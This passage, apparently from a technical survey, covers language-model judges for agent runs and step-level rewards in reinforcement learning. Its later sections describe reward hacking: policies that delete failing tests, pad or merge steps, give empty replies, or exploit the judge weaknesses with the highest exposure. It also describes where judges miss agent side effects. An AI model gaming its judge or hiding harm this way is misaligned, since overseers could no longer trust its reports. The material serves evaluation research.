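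Later results vary. *StructAgent* (2026) reports that a similar judge, using a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, agreed with people on 86 percent of 150 runs. The judge wrongly passed 4.7 percent of runs (about 7) and wrongly failed 9.3 percent (about 14). These are shares of all runs, since they add up to the 14 percent on which the judge and people disagreed. The share of bad runs that passed and the share of good runs that failed could be much higher.

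Rosset and colleagues tested WebJudge with o4-mini and found lower agreement, 72 percent on their internal runs and 64 percent on the external ones. WebJudge passed 22 percent of the bad internal runs and failed 33 percent of the good ones. With GPT-5.2, the model in the earlier comparison, it passed fewer bad runs but failed more good ones. The external runs used tasks from the same benchmark as the original test, so a different agent and different human labellers may explain much of the drop on those runs.

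### When the list is wrong

A judge can check every item correctly and still reach the wrong verdict if the list is wrong. If a model turns "sort by name within each department" into "sort by name", a run that ignores departments will pass. The opposite error is to invent a requirement. In one example from Rosset and colleagues, the task was to find a live music event and then find songs by its artists. An early version of their verifier also required ticket information and links, which the user hadn't requested, so it penalised agents that had done the task.

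Early versions of the verifier, which wrote and scored the list in one call, also tended to choose criteria that fitted what the agent had done. The verifier now writes the list before seeing the run so that the run can't influence the criteria. *OS-Themis* (2026), a judge for agents that operate graphical interfaces, instead picks milestones from the run and verifies each at its own step. This makes evidence easier to find, but a requirement the agent never attempted has no obvious step in the run. The system later refines its milestones and rechecks the verdict, which may catch some omissions.

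People can correct a list before the judge uses it, as they did for OSWorld-Pro. So the judge's scores there don't measure how well it would do with an unchecked list.

Some tasks have requirements that depend on circumstances. If a user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if those are unavailable, a judge shouldn't require both. Rosset and colleagues mark such criteria as conditional and drop those that turn out not to apply.

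When one requirement depends on another, a single mistake can also lose points several times. In another example, an agent had to find the band member with the longest surname and report that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then looked up Timberlake's net worth. The verifier deducted points for the wrong choice but not for the lookup. That is fair when scoring how well the agent worked, but the user still got the wrong answer, so the verifier judges the outcome separately.

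A detailed list can penalise a valid route that its writer didn't expect. Mind2Web-Live, an older web benchmark, checks for particular addresses or page elements, and Xue and colleagues point out that a change to the website can break those checks. *AgentVidBench* (2026), which tests agents that answer questions about videos, describes milestones by the evidence the agent needs, without naming a tool. A milestone such as "finds the departure time" allows more routes than "opens the timetable page". Requiring a fixed order can cause the same problem, since an agent might reasonably sort the price list before raising the prices.

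No list can name every way an agent might cause harm. Rosset and colleagues describe a run in which the user asked an agent to compare delivery options for a car part, and the agent also added the part to the shopping cart. Their verifier checks for side effects separately. That check can't be limited to steps that match a listed requirement, so the judge has to search the whole run again.

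## Judges that search the transcript and its environment with tools

An agentic judge chooses which steps to read as it goes. This is useful when the relevant steps can't be identified in advance, as when looking for unrequested side effects. The judge starts with a question, such as whether the agent's final claim is true, then searches the transcript or opens part of it, records what it finds and decides what to check next. It gives a verdict when it has enough evidence.

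You and colleagues write this loop as:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ), oₜ = Ω(aₜ), sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), ŷ = g(s_T)

Here sₜ is all the information the judge has after t checks, including the task and its own notes. The policy π picks the next check aₜ, which returns an observation oₜ, and u adds that observation to the notes. After T checks, g turns the notes into the verdict ŷ. The definition also covers judges that follow a checklist written in advance and stop after a fixed number of checks.

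Suppose a user asks an agent to move all of a shop's customer records to a new database. After 180 steps, the agent reports that it has moved all 1,240 records.

1. The judge reads the task and the final message, and asks whether there were 1,240 records to move.
2. It searches for "1,240" and finds the import log at step 151. The log matches the claim but doesn't give the size of the old database.
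3. It searches the early tool results for a count and opens step 6, where the old database reported 1,310 records.
4. It looks for the missing 70 and finds that the agent removed customers without an email address at step 88.
5. The user asked for all customers, so the judge fails the run.

With fixed chunks, a judge would have read step 6 without knowing that the number mattered, and a later judge could have used the number only if it was in the notes. The agentic judge went back to step 6 for it. But fixed chunks cover every step once, while this judge opened only three of the 180 steps. If the agent had also emailed the customer list to a stranger at step 120, this judge would have missed it.

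A judge that opens fewer steps doesn't always use fewer tokens, because each call usually resends the judge's work so far. In *AgentHorizon*, GPT-5.5 opened an average of 12 screenshots per run but processed about 514,000 input tokens, at a cost of $0.40.

### Searching the record and inspecting the environment

Some tools help a judge find evidence in the transcript, for example by searching the text or opening a screenshot. A judge that reads the whole transcript would already have this evidence in its input. Other tools let a judge inspect the files, database or screen that the agent left behind, which adds evidence that isn't in the transcript. In the database example, a judge could count the rows in the new database and discover that some of the 1,240 were never saved.

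Many systems let the judge inspect both the transcript and the environment. The judge in *WeaveBench* (2026), a test of computer-use agents, can open the agent's finished files and go through its steps. *APEX-Agents* (2026) instead gives its judge the agent's output and a log of what the agent changed, but no transcript. That judge matched 98.5 percent of 747 human labels on individual grading criteria. However, without the transcript, a judge could not check whether an agent asked for permission before making a change.

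*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared three judges. One read the transcript in a single call, another inspected only the environment, through read-only tools, and the third had both the transcript and the tools. The runs came from OS-Harm, a set of computer-use runs with human safety labels, and from two sets of planned attacks on files and browsers.

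| Evidence | OS-Harm: harmful runs caught (of 61) | OS-Harm: harmless runs flagged (of 86) | Files: harmful runs caught (of 44) | Browser: harmful runs caught (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 67% | 7% | 68% | 23% |
| Environment only | 64% | 16% | 89% | 95% |
| Both, one judge | 69% | 16% | 91% | 91% |
| Separate judges, fail if either flags | 77% | 17% | 93% | 95% |

The transcript judge missed harm that looked routine in the transcript, such as replacing the user's payment card with a decoy. The environment judge could not distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. It also missed runs in which the agent went along with a harmful instruction but changed nothing. The comparison covers only runs on which both judges reached a verdict, and the environment judge reached none on 26 of 75 browser runs.

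### Agent-as-a-Judge and DevAI

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of using an agent to judge other agents. Its test set, DevAI, has 55 small AI-development tasks, such as building a speech-emotion classifier and saving its accuracy to a given file. The tasks have 365 yes-or-no requirements, some of which depend on others. Three coding agents attempted every task. Three experts then judged each requirement separately and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus, which took 86.5 hours in total.

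The judge began with eight modules, and the best version kept five:

- *Graph* maps the project's files and how they depend on each other.
- *Locate* finds the files that a requirement refers to.
- *Read* opens them, including images and videos.
- *Retrieve* extracts relevant passages from the transcript.
- *Ask* decides whether the agent met the requirement.

Zhuge and colleagues dropped the planning module because it was unstable, and the memory module because one wrong judgment led to others. The projects were too small to benefit from the code-search module. Without a planner, the judge probably follows much the same steps for every requirement, so it has less freedom than the judge in the database example.

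They added the modules one at a time when judging OpenHands, one of the three coding agents. Agreement with the experts' consensus rose from 65 percent with *ask* alone to 76 with *graph*, 82 with *read* and 90 with *locate*. Adding *retrieve*, which searches the transcript, left agreement at 90, so the gain came from inspecting the files. For the other two agents, access to the transcript raised agreement by 3 to 4 points.

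The next table compares this judge with an ordinary language-model judge on OpenHands. The error rates are calculated from the published agreement and the share of requirements each judge accepted.

| Judge | Transcript available? | Agreement | Unmet requirements passed | Met requirements failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 60% | 7% | 83% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 71% | 26% | 34% |
| Agentic | No | 90% | 8% | 11% |
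| Agentic | Yes | 90% | 9% | 11% |

The main benefit was far fewer false fails. On average, a single expert agreed with the consensus 86 percent of the time, slightly less often than the agentic judge did. But the experts were three of the paper's authors, and Zhuge and colleagues seem to have chosen the judge's modules using the same tasks, which may make the judge look better than it is.

A full evaluation with the agentic judge cost $31 and took about two hours, compared with $30 and 11 minutes for the ordinary judge. Zhuge and colleagues estimate that the experts' time would cost about $1,300.

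### AJ-Bench

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) covers more kinds of work, with 155 tasks and 516 labelled runs involving web research, files and databases, and office documents. For everything except web research, Shi and colleagues replay the agent's actions to restore the environment's final state, which the judge can then explore.

Tools raised the average F1 score of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64 to 77 and that of GPT-5-mini from 59 to 72. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 without tools, so using a stronger model can help as much as adding tools to a weaker one.

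The F1 scores hide a difference between the two kinds of error. These are DeepSeek's error rates.

| Work judged | False passes, no tools | False passes, tools | False fails, no tools | False fails, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, broad | 44% | 41% | 30% | 17% |
| Web research, deep | 21% | 36% | 49% | 17% |
| Files | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
| Databases | 70% | 57% | 11% | 6% |
| Presentations | 11% | 11% | 54% | 21% |
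| Text documents | 39% | 28% | 25% | 17% |
| Spreadsheets | 33% | 19% | 28% | 21% |

False fails fell for every kind of task, but false passes barely changed for file tasks and rose sharply for deep web research. A developer who wants to filter out bad runs would therefore gain less than the F1 scores suggest.

The gains also depended on the model and the program running the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 7 points lower on file tasks with tools than without. GPT-5-mini's score on broad web research rose from 61 to 66 with tools in one program but fell to 51 in another.

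The results for office documents don't show which kind of tool helped, because the judge could both open earlier steps and click around in the live document. Clicking can also change the evidence. Setia and colleagues avoided this risk by using read-only tools.

Shi and colleagues sorted DeepSeek's mistakes by cause. In every group, most came from misreading a tool's output or reasoning badly from sound evidence. Missing tool calls accounted for at most 27 percent. But the categories overlap. In one case classed as misreading, the judge read an entire file containing a bug but never checked the faulty line.

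### Uneven gains on common benchmarks

A survey by You et al. compared five agentic judges with three reward models that reason before scoring but don't gather evidence. The best agentic judge, TIR-Judge, can run code while it reasons. The table shows accuracy on three widely used benchmarks.

| Benchmark | TIR-Judge | Other four agentic judges | Three reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89% | 52–88% | 80–86% |
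| RM-Bench | 84% | 50–67% | 70–74% |
| JudgeBench | 67% | 45–52% | 65–68% |

Checking before deciding isn't enough to make a judge better at these tests. But the judges use different underlying models with different training, so the table doesn't measure the effect of checking alone.

In all three benchmarks, a judge picks the better of two written answers on subjects such as maths, code and safety. Both answers are in the prompt, so the judge has no long record to search or database to inspect. The benchmarks can show whether running code or consulting other judges helps a judge compare answers, but not whether it can find the one relevant step among hundreds or stop searching at the right point.

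### Selective reading of long runs

*AgentHorizon* comes closer to testing this. It uses recordings of people doing computer work, with a median length of 121 steps. To create bad runs, annotators recorded two similar tasks and swapped their instructions. One version of each judge received all the screenshots and actions in a single call, and the other chose what to open. These are the results for four models on the 528 hardest cases, with unusable answers counted as errors.

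| Model | False passes, full read | False passes, tools | False fails, full read | False fails, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | 10% | 44% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 10% | 30% | 34% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 39% | 35% | 6% | 25% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 43% | 68% | 37% | 38% |

Of the eight models tested both with tools and reading the full run, four had higher balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on good and bad runs) with tools, and four had lower. Choosing what to read may not be the only cause of these differences, because the full-read judges received shrunken screenshots, merged in groups of four for some models. The program running the judge also affected the results, with Qwen scoring 70 percent in one program and 51 percent in another.

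The evidence from Sauron, the log-searching system described earlier, is more favourable. Sauron was much better at finding the marked errors in TRAIL's logs than a single-pass judge using the same model.

*Recursive language models* are another candidate for judging agent runs. They use code to explore a long input and can pass pieces of it to further model calls. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) tests them on long-context questions with known answers, but nobody seems to have published a test of them as judges.

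Several organisations offer or use tools for searching large collections of transcripts. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a common use of its product Docent, in which a model checks every transcript for one behaviour and a later step groups the findings. Transluce notes that each step can cite only what it received directly, so a summary may not link back to the original evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute says Inspect Scout can process thousands of transcripts in parallel. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, used language models to search transcripts for cheating because there were too many to read by hand. These accounts are not evidence of the tools' accuracy.

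### Stopping too early

A judge can't flag a problem in evidence it never opens. In *AgentHorizon*, the average number of screenshots a judge opened per run ranged from 1 to 30. Gemma 4 31B averaged exactly one, the minimum the prompt asked for. *WeaveBench* makes its judge view images one at a time to keep it from skimming past some of them.

Side effects should be especially easy to miss, because nothing in the task points to them. GPT-5.5 correctly named 24 percent of the bad side effects in *AgentHorizon*, compared with 73 to 78 percent of the other two kinds of mistake. None of the other nine models named more than 12 percent of the side effects. Some judges may have rejected these runs but given the wrong reason, so the figures don't show how many side effects they overlooked.

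A convincing transcript might also make a judge stop too soon. On the 150 OS-Harm runs, Setia and colleagues' environment judge averaged 24.1 tool calls, while the same model averaged 12.6 when it also had the transcript. They conclude that an account of what happened makes a judge stop investigating. In one browser run, the judge with both sources missed a harm that the environment judge had found.

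The judge with both sources clearly made fewer tool calls than the environment judge, but the effect on accuracy is uncertain. It caught slightly more harm on OS-Harm and the file tasks, and one fewer case in the browser. It may have made fewer calls simply because the transcript already contained information that the environment judge had to search for.

The harm from stopping early depends on whether something leads the judge to the fault. In the earlier example, a run has fifty chunks, and the judge flags 2 percent of clean chunks and 90 percent of faulty ones. Suppose the judge now opens only five chunks, and the bad run has one faulty chunk.

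| What the judge reads | Good runs that fail | Bad runs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 chunks | 64% | 4% |
| 5 chunks, chosen at random | 10% | 82% |
| 5 chunks, including the faulty one 80% of the time | 10% | 25% |
| 5 chunks, including the faulty one 95% of the time | 10% | 13% |

Selective reading greatly reduces false fails, because the judge has fewer chances to raise a false alarm. It works well for checking a specific claim, because the judge can tell from the claim what to search for, but it is poor at finding a rare fault that leaves no clue elsewhere, such as the email at step 120.

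Allowing a judge more rounds of tool use may help. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi and colleagues found that DeepSeek's scores rose as they raised the limit, especially when it had been low. But a judge that stops early won't use the extra rounds. Developers could instead require it to open every step that changed something outside the conversation, such as a payment or a deletion. They could also log which steps it opened and have a person read a random sample of the steps it skipped, to estimate how much it misses.

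### Scanning everything, then investigating

A hybrid judge first scans every chunk using little compute, then investigates the suspicious ones. If the scanner flags 95 percent of faulty chunks and 10 percent of clean ones, a stronger judge has five to six chunks to investigate per run. If that judge has the error rates from the example and all errors are independent, 10 percent of good runs fail and 13 percent of bad ones pass. These rates match the bottom row of the table, but the investigator no longer needs a clue from the task or the final message. The results will be worse if the scanner and the investigator tend to miss the same faults or raise the same false alarms.

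The scan can sometimes use pattern matching instead of a language model. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documentation lists pattern-based scanners alongside model-based ones, and a simple pattern could find every call to a payment tool. *EVIDENT* (2026) uses a more thorough method to test whether agents' answers rest on what appeared on screen. Its judge first catalogues the visible evidence in the screenshots without deciding whether the task succeeded, then checks the answer's claims against the catalogue. The judge follows fixed stages, but an investigator with tools could use the same kind of catalogue as an index.

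What the scanner looks for matters as much as how much it reads. In the earlier office run, neither purchase looks faulty by itself, so the scanner would have to give the investigator a list of every payment to expose the overspending.

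## Training experiments that use step judgments as rewards

STITCH, described earlier, uses a judge's scores to choose runs for a model to imitate. Reinforcement learning uses the scores more directly, as rewards. The model being trained, called the *policy*, attempts a task and receives a reward, and training makes behavior that earned a high reward more likely.

Many of the experiments below use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The policy attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an *advantage*:

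advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58.

When the only reward is for the outcome, every step in an attempt gets the same advantage. Training on a successful hundred-step run therefore reinforces its pointless searches as much as the edit that fixed the bug. If an agent succeeds only 5 percent of the time and its attempts are sampled in groups of eight, all eight fail in 66 percent of groups. The advantages in those groups are all zero, so the policy learns nothing from them. Step rewards could help with both problems.

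### How the formula changes the incentive

Suppose a judge scores each step of a coding agent's run from 0 to 1, and the agent could deal with a bug in three ways. The direct run has four steps that each score 0.9. The padded run adds six needless file reads that each score 0.8. The third run has nine steps that each score 0.9 and one that scores 0.1, in which the agent deletes the failing test. The last column shows how much the estimated chance of success changes over each run. That chance starts at 30 percent and ends at 95 percent for the first two runs and 5 percent for the third.

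| Run | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Change in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +65 points |
| Padded | 8.4 | 0.84 | 0.80 | +65 points |
| Deleted test | 8.2 | 0.82 | 0.10 | −25 points |

Summing the scores rewards extra steps whether or not they help, so deleting the test gets more than twice the reward of the direct fix. If most scores were negative, the policy would get a higher reward by stopping early.

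When the step scores are averaged, the run with the deleted test scores only 0.02 less than the padded run, and twenty more good steps would raise its score to 0.87.

When the reward is the minimum step score, the policy can increase it only by improving the worst step. Adding a step can only lower the reward or leave it unchanged, which may discourage exploration.

Rewarding each step by how much it changes the estimated chance of success removes the incentive to pad a run with extra steps. These changes always add up to the final estimate minus the starting one, so an agent can't earn extra reward by breaking something and then repairing it. Each step still gets its own reward, which can help the policy learn which steps mattered. But the total depends on the final estimate, so an agent that falsely convinces the judge that it has finished gets the full reward.

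### An early comparison

In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) tried several of these rules on maths problems. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a single reward, given at the end of each solution, that was the average, product, maximum or minimum of its step scores. For comparison, they also used a reward model that judged whether the whole solution contained an error.

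The maximum worked best on grade-school problems, where it raised accuracy by a third. The product also helped there, but the average and minimum did not. On harder competition problems, all four rules lowered accuracy, while the whole-solution reward raised it by about 18 percent. These gains are relative, and the model was very weak. It solved only 2.6 percent of competition problems in a side experiment that trained it on those problems alone. Pan and colleagues also varied the training settings between rules, so the results are poor evidence for choosing a rule today.

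### PURE and minimum-based credit

In standard reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for its own reward plus all later ones. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this sum is the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models, where a policy raises its reward without getting better at the task. The paper's method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum, so every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get zero.

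In practice they use a softened version, which replaces each score rᵢ with:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The lower a score, the more weight it gets. When T is close to zero, only the worst score counts. The table shows one training example, with T = 1. The first three steps only describe how to approach the problem, and the other six attempt to solve it.

| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the softened minimum |
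|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With the sum, training makes the introductory steps more likely and the attempted solution less likely. If the model had stopped after step 3, its total would have been 2.71, higher than the full attempt's 2.54. With the softened minimum, training makes every step less likely and penalizes step 5, the first mistake, the most.

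Training with the sum collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, average accuracy on five sets of maths problems had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to around 30 percent. Training with the minimum stayed stable for over 200 updates. The table shows each model's best average accuracy when trained with the minimum and when rewarded only for correct final answers.

| Model | Before training | Correct answers only | Step scores only | Step scores plus correct answers for a tenth of problems |
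|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

Training on step scores alone worked about as well as checking every answer, and it needed about 30 percent as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the problem sets. Combining the two worked best on all three models. On the largest maths model the combination led by 5 points, but about 4.5 of those points came from a single set of 40 problems.

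The minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In every experiment that used only step scores, the policy eventually learned to give an irrelevant reply, such as a thank-you, or no reply. The reward model has no information about whether anything follows the step it is scoring, so it scored a harmless sentence as a good first step. In one run this began at update 270, when rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

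### Learning step credit from outcomes

Jia and colleagues, whose strict first-error rule came up earlier, use a similar weighting to train the reward model itself from final answers. The model estimates the probability pₜ that a solution contains an error by step t, and the estimate for the whole solution is:

p = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

If the final answer is wrong, training raises p, mostly by raising the estimates that are already high, so the model learns which steps to blame while it learns to recognise errors. For estimates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8, the plain mean is 0.45, while p is 0.57 when α = 1 and 0.78 when α = 0.2.

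Using only the highest estimate failed. Because the last step's estimate already covers everything before it, the model learned to judge the solution there and gave meaningless values for the other steps. With the softened weights and a suitable α, a model trained only on whether each solution contained an error performed nearly as well as one trained on human labels for every step.

Jia and colleagues tested how well their model finds errors and chooses solutions, but did not use it to train a policy. They describe such training as an open problem because of reward hacking.

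### Rewarding web agents one action at a time

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that operate websites. The agent first browses live sites to collect situations. For each situation, it proposes several actions without carrying them out. The judge sees the task, the earlier actions, the proposed action and the current screenshot with the target marked, and accepts or rejects the proposal without seeing what the action would have done.

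GRPO then compares the proposals for the same situation. The method never adds up rewards over a run, so taking extra steps can't increase the policy's reward. The table shows success rates for this method and two alternatives. One imitates the agent's successful runs, and the other rewards the agent for proposing the same action as in a successful run.

| Test | Model | Before training | Imitation | Matching actions | Judge |
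|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 4B | 27.5% | 29.7% | 34.7% | 42.4% |
| WebVoyager | 8B | 25.6% | 31.8% | 33.8% | 43.2% |
| Mind2Web-Live | 4B | 18.1% | 26.4% | 27.8% | 34.7% |
| Mind2Web-Live | 8B | 20.8% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 4B | 16.7% | 23.7% | 29.9% | 28.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 8B | 12.2% | 26.9% | 26.2% | 28.2% |

The judge's rewards worked best in five of the six comparisons. Much of the gain probably comes from learning from more situations, since the two alternatives discard failed runs. When He and colleagues restricted every method to situations from successful runs, the 4B model reached 36.6 percent on WebVoyager with a small judge and 34.7 percent with matching.

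A stricter judge, GPT-5-mini, gave almost the same result, 36.8 percent, although it accepted about half of the proposals while the small judge accepted over 70 percent. Subtracting the group's average cancels some of a judge's general leniency. But the experiment has no baseline trained by reinforcement learning on outcomes alone. Another language model, GPT-5, decided which final runs had succeeded, so the gains could include runs that only look successful to a judge.

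### Combining step verdicts with the outcome

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, trained agents on desktop tasks from OSWorld and household tasks in a text game, ALFWorld. On the desktop, the judge gets a summary of earlier actions, the action under review, and the screenshots before and after it. It assesses each step three times, answering +1 or −1, and the step's reward is:

reward = outcome (+1 or −1) + average of the three verdicts

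GRPO-style training then compares steps at the same position in different attempts. A step that the judge unanimously accepts in a failed run gets 0, the same as a unanimously rejected step in a successful run. This means the judge can never make a step in a failed run worth more than one in a successful run.

Success on ALFWorld's unfamiliar tasks rose from 44.9 to 59.3 percent with a fixed judge, and to 63.6 percent when Wang and colleagues also trained the judge and adjusted task difficulty. On OSWorld, success in two categories excluded from training rose from 16.1 to 19.8 percent with a fixed judge, and to 21.3 percent with both additions.

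These gains are relative to the untrained agent. Wang and colleagues give only training curves for the comparison with outcome rewards, and the combined reward does better in both settings. They also varied the weight of the step verdicts on ALFWorld. Accuracy was 48.0 percent with a quarter of the usual weight, 54.1 percent with the usual weight and 53.3 percent with four times the usual weight. This suggests that the verdicts helped, and that agents can do well even when verdicts can outweigh the outcome.

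### Scoring how a coding agent worked

*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) directly compares outcome rewards with a reward based on how the agent worked, using agents that fix software bugs. One model writes criteria for each bug, such as which files the agent should change and how many steps it should need. A trained reward model then reads the finished run and scores it from 0 to 1 against these criteria. The whole run gets one score instead of a score for each step.

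The reward depends on this score s and on whether the code passes its tests:

- if the tests fail, reward = (1 − γ)s
- if the tests pass, reward = γ + (1 − γ)s

The constant γ is between 0.5 and 1. If γ = 0.7, failed runs earn at most 0.3 and successful ones at least 0.7. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems that each model solved.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Test results only | Test results and criteria |
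|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 37.8% | 36.2% | 38.9% |
| 30B | 59.2% | 61.1% | 63.5% |

Adding the criteria raised both models' scores by about 2.5 points and reduced the tokens used per problem by about 10 percent. The gain is only 12 to 14 problems, so either model's result alone could be due to chance. Training on test results alone left the smaller model slightly worse than before, so much of its advantage comes from avoiding that decline.

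Methods for training search agents combine step judgments and final outcomes in other ways. *CW-GRPO*, the method in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), has a judge estimate how much each round of searching contributed, then divides the credit for a correct answer accordingly. In failed runs, every round gets equal credit because it is hard to tell which one caused the failure. In *EG-GRPO* (2026), one model both grades the final answer and checks the evidence at each step. This is convenient, but the same weaknesses in the model may then affect both rewards.

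### Training raises the false-pass rate

Training a policy on a judge's rewards makes it produce more of whatever the judge accepts, including bad work. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of one unusual kind of bad step, which makes up 0.1 percent of bad steps, and 2 percent of all other bad steps. Its false-pass rate on ordinary runs is 2.1 percent. If training makes the unusual kind half of all bad steps, the rate rises to 46 percent, although the judge hasn't changed.

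Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which weaknesses a policy finds first. Their judges compared final answers to maths problems with a reference, so the study is indirect evidence about step judges. They measured how often each judge accepted 14 kinds of empty or formulaic answer, and how often the policy produced each kind. From these they calculated its *exposure*:

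exposure = answers per update × share of answers of that kind × judge's false-pass rate for it

With 256 answers per update, a trick that appears in 1 percent of answers and works 60 percent of the time has an exposure, or expected number of successes per update, of about 1.5. A trick that appears in 0.1 percent of answers and works 90 percent of the time has an exposure of about 0.23, so the policy will probably find the first one sooner.

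The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In those 12, the first trick it exploited always had the highest exposure, but had the highest false-pass rate in only six. Lyu and colleagues had first trained the policy to use these tricks occasionally, so that exploitation would be likely enough to study. Without that training, the policy did not exploit the judge in 300 updates.

Ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to which judge was harder to exploit. When two judges were tested with the same starting policies on hard problems, the policies exploited the judge with 97.9 percent accuracy in all three runs and the one with 93.3 percent accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge accepted two of the empty answers more than 60 percent of the time.

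A step judge may give a policy more opportunities to game the reward, because it grades every step and the policy often decides where a step ends. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, one way of calculating the average reward penalised solutions with more steps, and the policy learned to put everything into a single step. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) describes some policies that inflated the number of steps and others that reduced it. One of the paper's rewards includes 0.4 times the share of correct steps. If five of ten steps are correct, that part is worth 0.2, but adding ten trivial correct steps would raise it to 0.3.

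Their most successful reward avoids this by using only the final verdict, which the judge gives after explaining its assessment of each step. A maths model trained this way averaged 47.4 percent. It averaged 44.1 percent when the judge labelled the steps without explaining them, and 43.9 percent when the reward was for matching the known answer. Most of the gain therefore seems to depend on the explanations, and none of it required separate step rewards.

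The same pressure exists when developers optimise a prompt instead of a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge gave higher scores to explanations that contained certain keywords, so an automatic optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt to put them in every explanation. The scores rose, but the explanations did not improve.

### Limiting the damage

Developers can make step rewards depend on a verified outcome. Under Han and colleagues' formula, any run that passes the tests earns more than any run that fails. But this doesn't help when every attempt in a group fails. Suppose γ = 0.7, and the reward model gives one of eight failed runs a perfect score and the others 0.2. The rewards are then 0.3 for that run and 0.06 for each of the others. After GRPO divides by the small standard deviation, the high-scoring failed run has an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single passing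 run among eight would get with outcome rewards alone.

A stricter gate gives no process reward unless the outcome is good. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists Posterior-GRPO, which does this for code, and CW-GRPO's restriction to successful runs has a similar effect. A strict gate stops a policy from earning reward for failed runs that persuade the judge. It also prevents the policy from learning from groups in which every attempt failed, which was one reason for using step rewards.

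Either gate is only as reliable as the outcome check. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, the answer checker began accepting long, repetitive solutions, and training collapsed within five updates. Even a few verified outcomes may help. In their main experiments, correct answers for a tenth of the problems were enough to prevent the irrelevant replies.

Another approach is to train the judge alongside the policy. Wang and colleagues reward each verdict for agreeing with a combination of the run's outcome and the judge's other verdicts on the same step. If two of three verdicts accept a step in a failed run, training favours the one that rejected it. But if all three accept it, they get equal rewards, so their advantages are zero and training doesn't correct the judge. The method can therefore correct errors that the judge makes only some of the time, but not errors caused by a trick that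 fools it every time.

Some step rewards don't need a judge. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes three examples for search agents. StepSearch compares each query with known good queries, MT-GRPO checks whether a search succeeded and whether the results contain the answer, and Tree-GRPO compares the final outcomes of runs that branch from the same point. These rewards are harder to inflate with good wording than a judge's scores, but the first two need reference queries or answers.

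Blocking known tricks one at a time may achieve little. In each of four further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one trick the judge would have accepted, and the policy exploited a different one. A developer can instead keep some verified outcomes out of the reward and stop training when the judge's scores rise but the verified success rate doesn't. Someone also has to label a fresh sample of the trained policy's runs to measure the judge's current false-pass rate.
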